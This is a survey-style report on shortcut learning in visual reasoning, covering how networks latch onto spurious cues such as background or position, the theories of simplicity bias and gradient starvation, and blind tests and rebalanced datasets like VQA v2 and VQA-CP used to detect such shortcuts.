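# Shortcut learning and brittleness to irrelevant image changes in visual reasoning

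## What shortcuts are and what an irrelevant change is

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning system solves its training task with a rule that its designers did not intend and that stops working when conditions change. In visual reasoning, where a neural network answers questions about an image, the problem often shows up when someone changes the image in a way that has no bearing on the question. *Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) gives a simple example in which a picture shows a box between two spheres and the question is whether there is a box between the spheres. If the box is moved slightly towards one sphere, the answer is still yes, and any system that compares the positions of the three objects will get it right. Yet some networks with near-perfect scores on this type of question change their answers after moves that do not affect the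 correct answer.

Suppose the box happens to be near the middle of the frame in most training pictures with the answer "yes". A network could then learn to answer "yes" whenever it detects a box near the middle, and it would nearly always be right. Such a rule is a shortcut, which works on data like the training data but fails when an accidental cue changes. The cue, here the box's position in the frame, is the shortcut feature, which many papers call a spurious feature. The core feature is the property that determines the right answer, here the box's position relative to the spheres.

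Ordinary testing will not distinguish the two rules. An in-distribution test uses new examples drawn in the same way as the training data, so the box will again tend to be near the middle and the shortcut will again score well. Distinguishing the rules requires an out-of-distribution test, where the examples have different statistics from the training data, such as images with boxes scattered all over the frame.

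A famous example of a shortcut comes from Hans, a horse that the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that the horse got 90 to 100% of answers right when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not. When Pfungst fitted it with large blinders, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which it could see the questioner and 6% of the 35 in which it could not. Hans was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unintentionally when the taps reached the right number. Every public show had been an in-distribution test, because a questioner who knew the answer always stood in view.

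A control that removes a cue only some of the time can make a subject that depends on the cue appear not to need it. When Pfungst used an earlier, smaller pair of blinders, he often could not tell whether the horse had peeped around the edge, and Hans got 72% of these doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, so Hans seemed not to need to see anyone.

### Rules that fit, rules that pass and the rule people want

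*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a network might learn into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. The next contains the rules that fit the training set, some of which amount to memorising it. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test, and the smallest contains the intended rule, which also works out of distribution. Shortcuts are the rules that pass the in-distribution test but are not the intended one.

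Their worked example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The table sorts five possible rules for this task.

| Rule for answering "star" | Fits the training set | Passes an in-distribution test | Works when position and size vary freely |
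| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The picture contains a white pixel | No | No | No |
| The picture matches a memorised star picture | Yes | No | No |
| The object is at top right or bottom left | Yes | Yes | No |
| The object covers many white pixels | Yes | Yes | No |
| The object has the shape of a star | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The network learned the rule about position. It did very well on new pictures with the old layout but no better than random guessing once position no longer predicted the label. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the preference for shape over position came from the people who set the task, and nothing in the training pictures reflected it. The design of a network also affects which rule it learns. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image.

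In the star and moon pictures the cue always agrees with the label, but many datasets contain exceptions, which allow a finer measurement. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) divides training data into majority groups, where the shortcut feature agrees with the label, and minority groups, where it does not. One of its test cases is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network that the 2019 team trained in the standard way was 60.0% accurate on its worst group, but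 the minority groups are so small that its average accuracy was still 97.3%.

### Visual questions and the models that answer them

The question about the box is an instance of visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed a free-form version of the task in *VQA* and released a dataset of about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. It is difficult to tell from such data why a model gets an answer right or wrong. A wrong answer may come from poor recognition, poor reasoning or missing general knowledge, and a right one may come from exploiting a habit of the people who wrote the questions.

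Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built the *CLEVR* benchmark to remove most of this uncertainty. The name is pronounced "clever", in honour of the horse. A program first generates a scene graph, a list of the objects in a scene with their attributes and positions. Each scene has three to ten objects, and each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder in one of two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Graphics software then renders the scene as an image, with small random shifts of the camera and lights.

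The questions come from templates, and each question has a short program that computes the right answer from the scene graph. For "How many red things are there?" the program is count(filter_color(red, scene())), which takes all the objects, keeps the red ones and counts them. The generator throws out questions that are ambiguous or that mention an object needlessly, and it samples so that the possible answers within a family of similar questions come up about equally often. The dataset has 100,000 images and nearly a million questions.

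CLEVR has only four spatial relations (left, right, in front and behind), so the question about the box would have to be something like "Is there a cube that is right of the red sphere and left of the blue sphere?" But nobody has to judge by eye whether moving the cube changes the answer, because the same program, run on the updated scene graph, gives the right answer for the new scene. Mouselinos and colleagues rely on this check when they search for arrangements that fool a model.

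In Raven-style matrix puzzles, familiar from intelligence tests, one must know a puzzle's rules before calling a change to it irrelevant. The solver sees a grid of panels, usually three by three, in which shapes vary according to unstated rules, and must pick the panel that belongs in the empty last place. Colour may have no bearing on the answer in one grid but determine it in another. The survey *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019) lists RAVEN, a dataset of such puzzles, alongside CLEVR as a resource for image reasoning.

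The first CLEVR models were mostly networks built for that one benchmark. More recent studies focus on vision-language models (VLMs), general-purpose models that take images and text and produce text. A reasoning VLM is a VLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers usually make one by training an ordinary VLM further, using written-out solutions, another model's outputs, or reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*). The ordinary model and its reasoning version then share an architecture, which makes them convenient to compare.

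### Two requirements

Let x be an image, q a question, f(x, q) the answer a model gives and a(x, q) the right answer. Let t be some change to the image. The invariance requirement is:

if a(t(x), q) = a(x, q), then f(t(x), q) = f(x, q).

A change that meets the condition on the left is answer-preserving. Whether a change preserves the answer depends on the question as well as the image. For example, sliding the box towards one sphere preserves the answer to "Is there a box between the spheres?" but may change the answer to "Which sphere is nearer to the box?"

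The requirement only compares the model's answers with each other. A model that wrongly answers "no" both before and after the slide still meets it, so studies report consistency and accuracy separately.

Its counterpart covers answer-changing edits, after which the right answer is different:

if a(t(x), q) ≠ a(x, q), then f(t(x), q) ≠ f(x, q).

If someone moves the box beyond the left-hand sphere, "yes" should become "no". A model that ignores the image shows why this second requirement is needed. Its answer depends only on the question, so f(x, q) = g(q) for some function g. Then f(t(x), q) = g(q) = f(x, q) for every possible change t. The model satisfies the invariance requirement perfectly on any set of images, but it always violates the second requirement. A study that makes only answer-preserving changes would rank it as the most robust model possible.

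For questions with more than two possible answers, requiring only that the answer change after a relevant edit is still a rather weak test, since a model might change its answer to another wrong one. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) set a stricter test in *Towards Causal VQA*. They edit photographs by removing objects, and call an edit invariant if the object is irrelevant to the question and covariant if removing it should change the answer in a predictable way. Their covariant edits remove one of the objects the question asks the model to count. They score the model as consistent only if its new count is one lower than its earlier count, whether or not the earlier count was correct.

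### Four kinds of change to an image

Researchers have tested networks with several sorts of answer-preserving change, and a failure means something different in each case.

Optimised pixel noise is the least visible kind of irrelevant change. An algorithm searches for a faint pattern δ that makes one particular model fail when added to the image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines robustness to this noise as the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all patterns smaller than some budget b, where f is the model, x is the image and y is the correct label. This measures the worst case for that model, and such patterns seldom arise by accident.

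Corruptions such as blur, fog, sensor noise and heavy compression arise by accident, and nobody designs them for a particular model. The natural measure is therefore an average, the mean of P(f(c(x)) = y) over a collection of corruptions c. Hendrycks and Dietterich assembled 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. For current VLMs, a corruption's strength is a poor predictor of its effect. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) found that mild glass blur, which looks like frosted glass, lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 percentage points on the general benchmark MMBench, while a severe loss of brightness lowered them by 1.6.

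Rearranging a scene, such as by sliding the box, changes only the positions of the objects. The objects themselves and the sharpness of the image stay the same.

A distractor is meaningful content that has no bearing on the question. Sun and colleagues also required theirs to be plausible and true. In one of their examples, the task is to choose the group of kittens that fits a description, and the distractor is a red oval labelled "Five Cats" around a wrong option. That option does show five cats, but they don't fit the rest of the description. Such distractors are more targeted than the clutter a camera would pick up by chance, because the instructions for creating them encouraged additions that lead to a specific wrong answer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses extra objects instead, and classifies them as aligned with, conflicting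 with or irrelevant to what the question asks about. This distinction affects how to interpret the results, because an aligned object may push a model towards the right answer and make it look more robust than it is.

From here on, this report focuses mainly on rearranged scenes and added distractors. A model that fails on a blurred image may have been unable to make out the box. Sliding the box or adding a label leaves everything the model needs clearly visible, so a wrong answer is better evidence that the model relied on something other than the core feature.

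### How to express a drop

Three figures recur in the experiments. For example, a model might answer 100 questions and get 80 right on the original images and 72 on the changed ones.

- The accuracy drop is the difference, 8 percentage points.
- Relative robustness is accuracy on the changed images divided by accuracy on the originals: 72/80, or 90%.
- Retention is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct. Suppose that 68 of the 80 survive and that 4 answers which used to be wrong are now right, which makes up the 72. Retention is then 68/80, or 85%.

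Retention is lower than relative robustness here because the four gains offset a third of the twelve losses in the overall count. When answers flip in both directions, overall accuracy can stay almost the same even though many individual answers change.

The accuracy drop and relative robustness can rank models in opposite orders. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, distractors lowered the accuracy of the reasoning VLM Vision-R1 from 77.1% to 66.0%, and that of another, R1-OneVision, from 71.9% to 61.3%. Vision-R1 lost more points but kept a larger fraction of its original accuracy, 85.6% against 85.2%. These differences are too small to favor either model, but they are a reason to look at the raw accuracies as well.

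Relative robustness also has a rough floor, which varies by benchmark. Saxena and colleagues ran their models with the images removed. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of professional-level questions from many subjects, the smallest Qwen3-VL model scored 31.5% with the images and 24.4% without them, so a change that completely wiped out the image would still leave its relative robustness at around 77%. On MMBench the same model fell from 88.4% to 40.2%, which puts the floor near 45%. A relative robustness of 90% is therefore a worse sign on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench. To correct for this, Saxena and colleagues divide the accuracy drop by the number of points the model gains from seeing the image.

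## Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the training loss. The loss measures only how far the network's answers to the training examples are from the right ones. Two rules that give identical answers to all of those examples have the same loss, so minimising it does not favour either one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) repeats a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network trained on the book could learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. Either way its training loss is zero, but following arrows is no use in a new game, which has no arrows.

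Networks strongly favour whichever feature is easier to learn, whether that is the core feature or the shortcut, sometimes even when it predicts the training labels less well.

### Simplicity bias

Explanations from around 2020 held that neural networks favour simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a vehicle in the bottom half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to work out the label. Four standard image classifiers learned the task perfectly. Shah and colleagues then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images, so that the shuffled half no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits scrambled the classifiers' outputs, but shuffling the vehicles left them essentially unchanged. One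 of the four classifiers got 95.4% right when it had only the vehicles to go on, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature, with one class at low values and the other at high values, needs one piece. A 7-slab feature, in which the classes alternate across seven bands, needs six. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on a linear feature and a 3-slab feature that are both perfectly predictive, relies on the linear one. Its weights on the linear feature end up larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

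In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more cues at once. They trained networks on pictures of plain shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each determined the label, then tested them on pictures where the cues conflicted. Three different types of network all relied mainly on colour. When colour was left out, they relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than on gender or age.

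Their explanation is that far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. As a rough measure of complexity, they looked for the smallest network that could memorise the labels from each cue. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and 273,000 were not enough for orientation. They also took networks that already relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed the weights and resumed training. The larger the disturbance, the more the networks shifted to relying on colour. These results fit the explanation well, but a ranking of four cues in one artificial dataset is a limited test of it.

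In these experiments every feature was perfectly predictive. Shah and colleagues also tried a linear feature that predicted the right label only 95% of the time, alongside several 7-slab features that were always right. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on new data. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training set, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong instead of learning the 7-slab features. Without the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples scored 100% on new data.

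### How a less predictive feature gets ahead

One step of logistic regression, about the simplest classifier there is, shows how a weaker cue can take the lead. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature x_c is also +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of examples. The shortcut feature x_s is +4 or −4, and its sign matches the label in 85%. The model computes

f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c

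and answers with the sign of f. Its loss is the average of log(1 + e^(−yf)), and both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. At the start f is zero for every example, and the first step changes each weight by η/2 times the average of y multiplied by that feature, where η is the learning rate. These averages are

- for the shortcut, 4 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 2.8
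- for the core feature, 1 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.8

A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value. If we leave out the common factor η/2, after one step the shortcut contributes (0.7 × 4) × 4 = 11.2 and the core feature contributes 0.8. The scale of 4 counts twice because it increases both the shortcut's weight and its value. The shortcut therefore contributes 14 times as much as the core feature, and it determines the prediction on every example where the two disagree.

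A linear model can correct this later in training. If the two features make their mistakes independently for a given label, the loss is lowest when the shortcut contributes log(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, and the core feature contributes log(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20. The model then follows the core feature whenever the two disagree. Scale no longer matters, because a feature four times as large gets a quarter of the weight. Training moves towards this minimum because the examples that the shortcut gets wrong keep a high loss, and the core feature is right on nine out of ten of them.

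Networks with hidden layers may never make the correction. One proposed reason is gradient starvation, a term that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) uses for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones. With the loss used above, two-class cross-entropy, each example's effect on the weights is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. Once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, the example has almost no further effect, and its other features stop getting stronger.

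*Gradient Starvation* turns this into a definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the training data and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0,

which means that strengthening i weakens the network's final response to j. The paper contains a proof that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one, provided that the learning of the two is slightly coupled. The proof is for two-class tasks and for networks so wide that their output is nearly a linear function of their weights.

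In the same paper's experiment with coloured digits, networks had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A standard network got 23.7% of the test images right. Adding a penalty on large outputs, which is meant to stop the learning of one feature from blocking the learning of another, raised this to 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test conditions to tune the training settings. The network trained with the penalty had learned the digits' shapes, but it had still learned the colour shortcut too. On coloured images with no digit, it scored 9.4%, the same as the standard network, so it must have been following colour.

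### Predictivity and availability

In this account, a feature's strength combines its predictivity and its availability, which the logistic regression example treated separately. Predictivity is how often the feature gives the right label when used alone (85% and 90% in the example). Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input, which the example represented by the feature's scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets in which they could vary the two separately.

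Each example starts with a label y of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The hidden numbers come from normal distributions with means yμ_s and yμ_c and a variance of 1, and within each class they have a correlation of 0.6 in the main experiments. The predictivity of feature i is

ρ_i = Pr(sign(z_i) = y), which requires μ_i = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ_i − 1),

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 90% needs a mean of 1.28, and 85% needs 1.04.

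The network never sees z_s and z_c directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions of length 1. The factor α_i is the feature's amplification, the first of two ways to vary availability. It can stand for a feature with a wide range of values or for one that many parts of the input repeat. The other way is nesting, which means passing a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input. The more layers there are, the more work it takes to recover the feature.

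To find out what a trained model relies on, Hermann and colleagues gave it 900 probes, covering an even grid of values of z_s and z_c. With ŷ_i equal to 1 if the model puts probe i in the positive class and 0 otherwise, its reliance on the shortcut is

reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| ),

where n is the number of probes. A model that uses only the shortcut scores +1, one that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses them equally scores 0.

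Some use of the shortcut is perfectly reasonable, since it carries information about the label. With predictivities of 85% and 90%, for example, the best possible classifier still gives the shortcut some weight, about two fifths of what it gives the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore define

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier.

A positive bias means that the model leans on the shortcut more than the statistics justify.

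Networks with eight layers preferred the more available feature when both had a predictivity of 90%. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Bias also grew with network depth in a test where the shortcut had a predictivity of 85% and 64 times the core feature's amplification. Linear networks showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. (The usual nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which outputs positive inputs unchanged and zero otherwise.) When amplification was equal, networks preferred a feature with little nesting to a deeply nested one.

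All these networks minimised squared error, whereas *Gradient Starvation* gives its proof for cross-entropy. Shortcut bias therefore does not depend on cross-entropy, though gradient starvation may still contribute to it.

For images, Hermann and colleagues represented the two features as a circle and a square, each coloured according to its hidden number. They varied availability by changing the shapes' pixel footprint, the area each one covers. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square. When the circle was four times as large, the classifier relied on it too much even if it was less predictive than the square. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the objects in front of them, which may be one reason backgrounds so often become shortcuts.

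The team then returned to Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the "wrong" surroundings fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all made the networks rely more on the bird. Counting how often a cue goes with the answer is therefore not enough to tell how strongly a network will rely on it, since a small, faint cue and a large, bright one can be equally predictive but have very different effects.

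### What the kernel argument proves

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why linear and nonlinear networks differ. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The network's architecture determines the similarity function, or kernel. Their analysis covers only two-layer networks, assumes that examples within each class hardly vary, and replaces the exact ReLU kernel with one based on a rough quadratic approximation to it.

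They then change the amplification of one feature slightly and work out how far the learned function moves. If it moves more for feature 1 than for feature 2, the network is more sensitive to feature 1. In a linear network the two sensitivities are always equal, whatever the amplifications. In a ReLU network the first eight derivatives are equal too, and a difference appears in the ninth:

|ζ_1| − |ζ_2| = K (a_1²μ_1² − a_2²μ_2²).

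Here ζ_i is the sensitivity to feature i, a_i is its amplification, and μ_i is the mean that sets its predictivity. K is a positive quantity that does not affect the sign. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and mean. If two features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. It is also more sensitive to a feature with a predictivity of 85% than to one with 90% if the first feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times as large, which is the ratio of their means (1.28/1.04).

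The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, which could well be tiny because the difference first appears in a ninth derivative. Only the experiments can show whether the bias is large. The proof covers only wide two-layer ReLU networks under these approximations, although Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks. The kernel also stays fixed during training, so the argument leaves out how real networks build new features.

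### A simple shortcut against XOR

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a network that does learn its own features. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is

y = −x_1 x_2,

which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR. Neither x_1 nor x_2 is any use alone, so a network has to learn to combine them. The third number, x_3, is the shortcut. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples (the majority group) and is its opposite in the remaining share λ (the minority group). The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

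The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and starts with small random weights. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimating each step from a batch of new examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked how fast each unit's weights grew in the direction of the shortcut and in the direction needed for XOR, and found three phases. In the table, η is again the learning rate and θ is the size of the initial weights.

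| Phase | Number of steps, up to a constant | Shortcut | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each unit's weights take on the signs that make it push the output towards x_3 | Stays close to its starting level |
| Ib | log log d / η | Grows exponentially and comes to determine the output | Grows from a much smaller base |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | Keeps growing, but more and more slowly | Hardly grows at all |

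In phase Ib the XOR weights are not yet suppressed. Weights in both directions grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the shortcut weights also get a constant push that is larger by a factor of about √d, which gives them a decisive head start. By phase II the network is confident about nearly all the majority examples, so they contribute very little to the gradient, and their contribution to learning XOR shrinks exponentially as confidence rises.

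The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C), accuracy by the end of phase II is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group, where C is a large constant. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy to 0. Phase II ends after about as much training as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut.

The result holds only if λ is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority share must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The reason is a tug-of-war in phase II. Let ψ be the network's typical confidence in the answer that the shortcut suggests. Majority examples strengthen the shortcut with a force proportional to (1 − λ)(1 − ψ), which fades as confidence rises. Minority examples weaken it with a force proportional to λψ. The net force is

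(1 − λ)(1 − ψ) − λψ = 1 − λ − ψ,

which reaches zero when confidence equals the majority share. With a minority of 10%, the shortcut stops growing at a confidence of 90%. If λ shrinks fast enough, phase II ends before the network gets that far. Because the condition describes what happens as d increases, it does not supply a safe minority share for any particular dataset.

When λ is constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, but it suggests the opposite. They simulated networks with ten hidden units on inputs of 100 numbers. With a large enough minority share, the shortcut weights grew and then shrank, and at around step 500 several units began to learn XOR. In similar simulations with 50 units, networks eventually classified both groups perfectly. The shortcut remained, with some units specialising in XOR and others in x_3. This is encouraging for retraining methods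 that rely on a network having learned the core feature but underusing it.

They also solved a simplified version with a single unit. In this version XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut for any constant λ, after growing at a rate of

R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ).

XOR grows at a rate of about 0.40 when the minority share is 10% and about 0.09 when it is 1%, so having a tenth as many exceptions slows its growth by a factor of more than four. There is still no full proof for constant λ.

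Other studies disagree about whether longer training helps. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour early and the digits later. Smaller batches weakened the shortcut bias, and random noise in the images strengthened it. Their explanation assumes that the network contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, found that simplicity bias can intensify late in training, and they suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions. Their experiments used the images of digits and vehicles, where the digit always gives the right answer. The disagreement may depend on whether the training data includes examples where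 the shortcut fails. Without such examples, once a network gets every training image right from the digit, further training does little to make it learn about vehicles.

### When more data removes a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, approach the question through the amount of training data. Suppose that someone wants to send the labels of N training images to a colleague who already has the images. They could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever corrections the rule needs. The total length of the message is

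L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe rule p and D(p) is the average number of bits per image needed to correct it. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network ends up with approximately the rule that makes this total smallest.

A simple rule wins when N is small because it is cheap to describe. A more accurate rule wins when N is large because its savings add up. The switch from a shortcut to the core feature comes at

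N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

For example, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label, and a core rule that is right 90% of the time leaves 0.47. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the better choice at about 7,100 examples.

If the shortcut predicts the training labels as well as the core feature does, the formula's denominator is zero, and the model will not switch to the core feature however much similar data is added. The red arrows in the chess book are a shortcut of this kind, so more books with arrows would not help. More varied data can still help, because it makes the shortcut less predictive and the switch happen sooner.

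More data can even introduce a shortcut. Marty and colleagues trained networks on images of digits that had both a colour and a watermark, a small pattern at the edge. The images came from several simulated sources, each with its own collection of watermarks, so a network could improve its predictions by memorising the watermarks. With a moderate amount of data, the networks relied on the digit. With more data, they switched to the watermarks, which were more predictive but would be useless on images from a new source. Enlarging the collections of watermarks delayed the switch. This case does not fit the idea that shortcuts are always simpler than the core feature.

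Across their experiments, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched correlated at 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory implies, since real networks used a mixture of features near the crossover. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training a network on one feature at a time and adding up its excess errors while it learns, so a "simple" rule is by definition one that such networks learn from few examples. The calculation therefore predicts which feature a network will use when several are present, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

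Shah and colleagues' experiment with the 95% feature shows that a training set can be large enough for networks to learn the core feature but still too small to make them give up the shortcut. Their networks learned the perfect features when nothing else was available, but did not switch to them when the 95% feature was present. In terms of compression, the crossover may lie at a larger N.

### What remains unexplained about large pretrained models

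Nearly all of this work concerns networks trained from scratch on one task with a few labels. A VLM has already learned from a large and varied collection of images and text before training on a particular task, which could change how available every feature is. Marty and colleagues suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that pretraining shortens the description of the core rule, so that a model needs fewer examples to adopt it.

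Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. Pretraining helped, but the network still relied more on the background when the background was more available. This shows that pretraining does not automatically remove the bias. However, a ResNet-50 with a new final layer is very different from a VLM that writes out its answers, so the experiment does not show how much of the bias remains in larger models.

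The theories also assign each feature a single predictivity for a single label, but in visual question answering the core feature changes with the question. They therefore cannot represent a model that uses colour correctly for one question and is misled by it in the next.

These theories also explain only errors that come from a regularity in the training data. When a red oval around a wrong option changes a VLM's answer, the model may have learned in training that circled options tend to be right. It may instead have misread the instructions or made a mistake in its written reasoning that had nothing to do with such a pattern. The theories don't predict how often each of these causes occurs.

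## Checking whether questions can be answered without the evidence

A blind test removes the image, or some other part of a question that should be necessary, and runs the model on what is left. It is usually the first check for shortcuts because it requires no new data or image editing. If the blind score is well above chance, a model can answer some of the questions without the evidence, so a correct answer to one of them does not show that the model used the image.

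### Running the test

1. Remove the image, but leave the question, the answer choices and the instructions exactly as they were.
2. Compare the score with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer.
3. Train a model on the blind input and test it on questions it has not seen.

Always giving the most common answer can score much higher than guessing at random. In the original VQA dataset, a random pick from the 1,000 most common answers would nearly always be wrong, but answering "yes" to every question scores 29.66%. The third step matters because a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset can use only the cues it already knows, and the dataset may contain other patterns that a model learns only after seeing thousands of examples.

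Some models cannot run without an image, so researchers give them a blank one. For *HumanVQA* (2026), every model answered 960 questions twice, the second time with either the text alone or a plain grey picture. Accuracy was 57–94% with the real images and 49–60% without them.

A VLM may score low without the image partly because it has trouble with missing input. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared the VLM LLaVA with Vicuna, the language model inside it, on exam questions that never had images. LLaVA did consistently worse, although both models received identical text. A text-only model is therefore worth running as well as the VLM with its image removed.

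### Answers that follow from the question

When Agrawal and colleagues released the original VQA dataset in 2015, they also tested how well its questions could be answered without the images. A network trained on the questions alone got 50.39% right, and a similar network that also received the images got 57.75%. People scored 40.81% without the images and 83.30% with them. Seeing the images therefore raised accuracy by 42 points for people but only 7 for the network. Without the images, the network beat people, presumably because it had learned which answers were common in this dataset.

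Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced some of these habits to the people who wrote the questions, who could see the images and so asked "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" only about pictures with clock towers. Always answering "yes" to questions starting "Do you see a" scored 87%. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those starting "How many".

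The VQA v2 dataset was designed to pair each question with two similar images that have different answers, making it harder to answer from the question alone. Crowd workers saw 24 images similar to the original and were asked to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new image. The dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The balancing is incomplete. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, since some alternatives, such as bananas that aren't yellow, are hard to find. In about 9% of cases, the new answer was the same as the old one.

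Models trained on the old dataset did worse on the balanced one. The question-only network's accuracy fell from 48.21% to 41.40%, and that of MCB, which won the 2016 VQA Challenge, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. Training on the balanced data raised MCB to 59.14%, but it also raised the question-only network to 43.01%. A model that sees only the question can still score above chance on paired images. It must give both images in a pair the same answer, which can be right for only one of them, so it can score up to 50%.

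Scoring the pairs reveals more than average accuracy does. One model averaged 54.57% accuracy on the balanced data but got both images right in only 17.7% of pairs, and it gave the same answer to both images in 49.4%.

In VQA v2, each type of question still has the same common answers in the training and test sets, so a model that learns those answers benefits. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) re-split the data to create VQA-CP ("changing priors"), in which the common answers differ between the two sets. They grouped questions with the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. For example, "white" might be a common answer to "What color is the" questions in training, while "black" is common in the test.

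| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common training answer for each type of question | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Question-only network | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| SAN, a network that attends to parts of the image | 52.02% | 24.96% |
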